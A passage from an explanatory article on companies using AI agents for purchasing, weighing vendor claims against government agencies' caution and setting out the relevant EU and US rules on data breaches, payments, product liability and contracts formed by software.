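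Vendors meanwhile sell agents for the work that the agencies would exclude. Pactum's agents negotiate contracts for Walmart, and Google has designed a protocol for agents that make payments. The commercial argument is that agents can do work that staff have no time for, such as bargaining with thousands of small suppliers. Anthropic also argues that if people approve nearly everything, an automated check may protect a company better than a tired employee. It reports that business users of its automated mode ship about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt such a mode early may have been faster anyway. Human purchasing is not safe either, as losses to business email compromise show.

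Anthropic and the agencies disagree about whether controls can make a risky job safe, but their positions are closer than they look. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The agencies' guidance includes rules for high-stakes actions, such as approval by several agents and a person. Those rules would be unnecessary if the agencies expected everyone to keep to low-risk tasks.

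That depends on the task. Purchasing includes both booking a dock slot and changing a bank account, and the same answer shouldn't cover both. With the tiers above, an agent that moves deliveries or drafts routine orders comes close to the agencies' idea of a low-risk task. No test result so far gives a company good reason to let an agent redirect payments, which is far from low-risk. The agencies would probably still object to the example company's agent reading confidential prices. A cautious company could remove that access, though the agent would then be less useful.

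### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The agencies' advice isn't binding, and no general rule in the EU or the United States forbids a private company from letting an agent buy things. Most of the law that would settle a dispute is older than these agents. After the gym case, the lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. According to The Next Web, he said the user, the designer of the agent, the developer of the model or the operator of the vulnerable system might be liable instead. He was speaking about Australia, but courts elsewhere would be choosing among much the same parties.

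In the EU, the AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Ordinary purchasing isn't on that list, so three other sets of rules matter more to the example company:

- The General Data Protection Regulation requires suitable security for personal data, which includes suppliers' names and emails. A company must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.
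- The NIS2 directive, through national laws, requires many medium-sized and large manufacturers of machinery to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.
- Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer in euros. This would often expose a thief's account. However, business customers may opt out when they submit payments in batches, and a purchasing team that pays weekly might do so without realising what it gives up.

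The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company couldn't use it to recover a stolen $6,000 and would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

In the United States, state law decides most of these questions. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The example company would therefore struggle to get out of an order on the grounds that its agent placed it by mistake. For bank transfers, state commercial codes generally leave the loss with the business if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. Federal protections for consumers' electronic payments don't cover business accounts.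 The company's claim against its bank would be even weaker in the bank-detail fraud, because its own staff released the payment.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Every US state has a law on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must maintain internal accounting controls, and domestic ones must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

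Under both systems, a company that loses money through its agent will usually bear the loss unless a contract shifts it. Vendors' standard terms often cap their liability at the fees paid, which could be far below $60,000. Before signing, a buyer can ask for a higher cap, prompt notice of any breach and access to the logs, since fault would be hard to prove without them.
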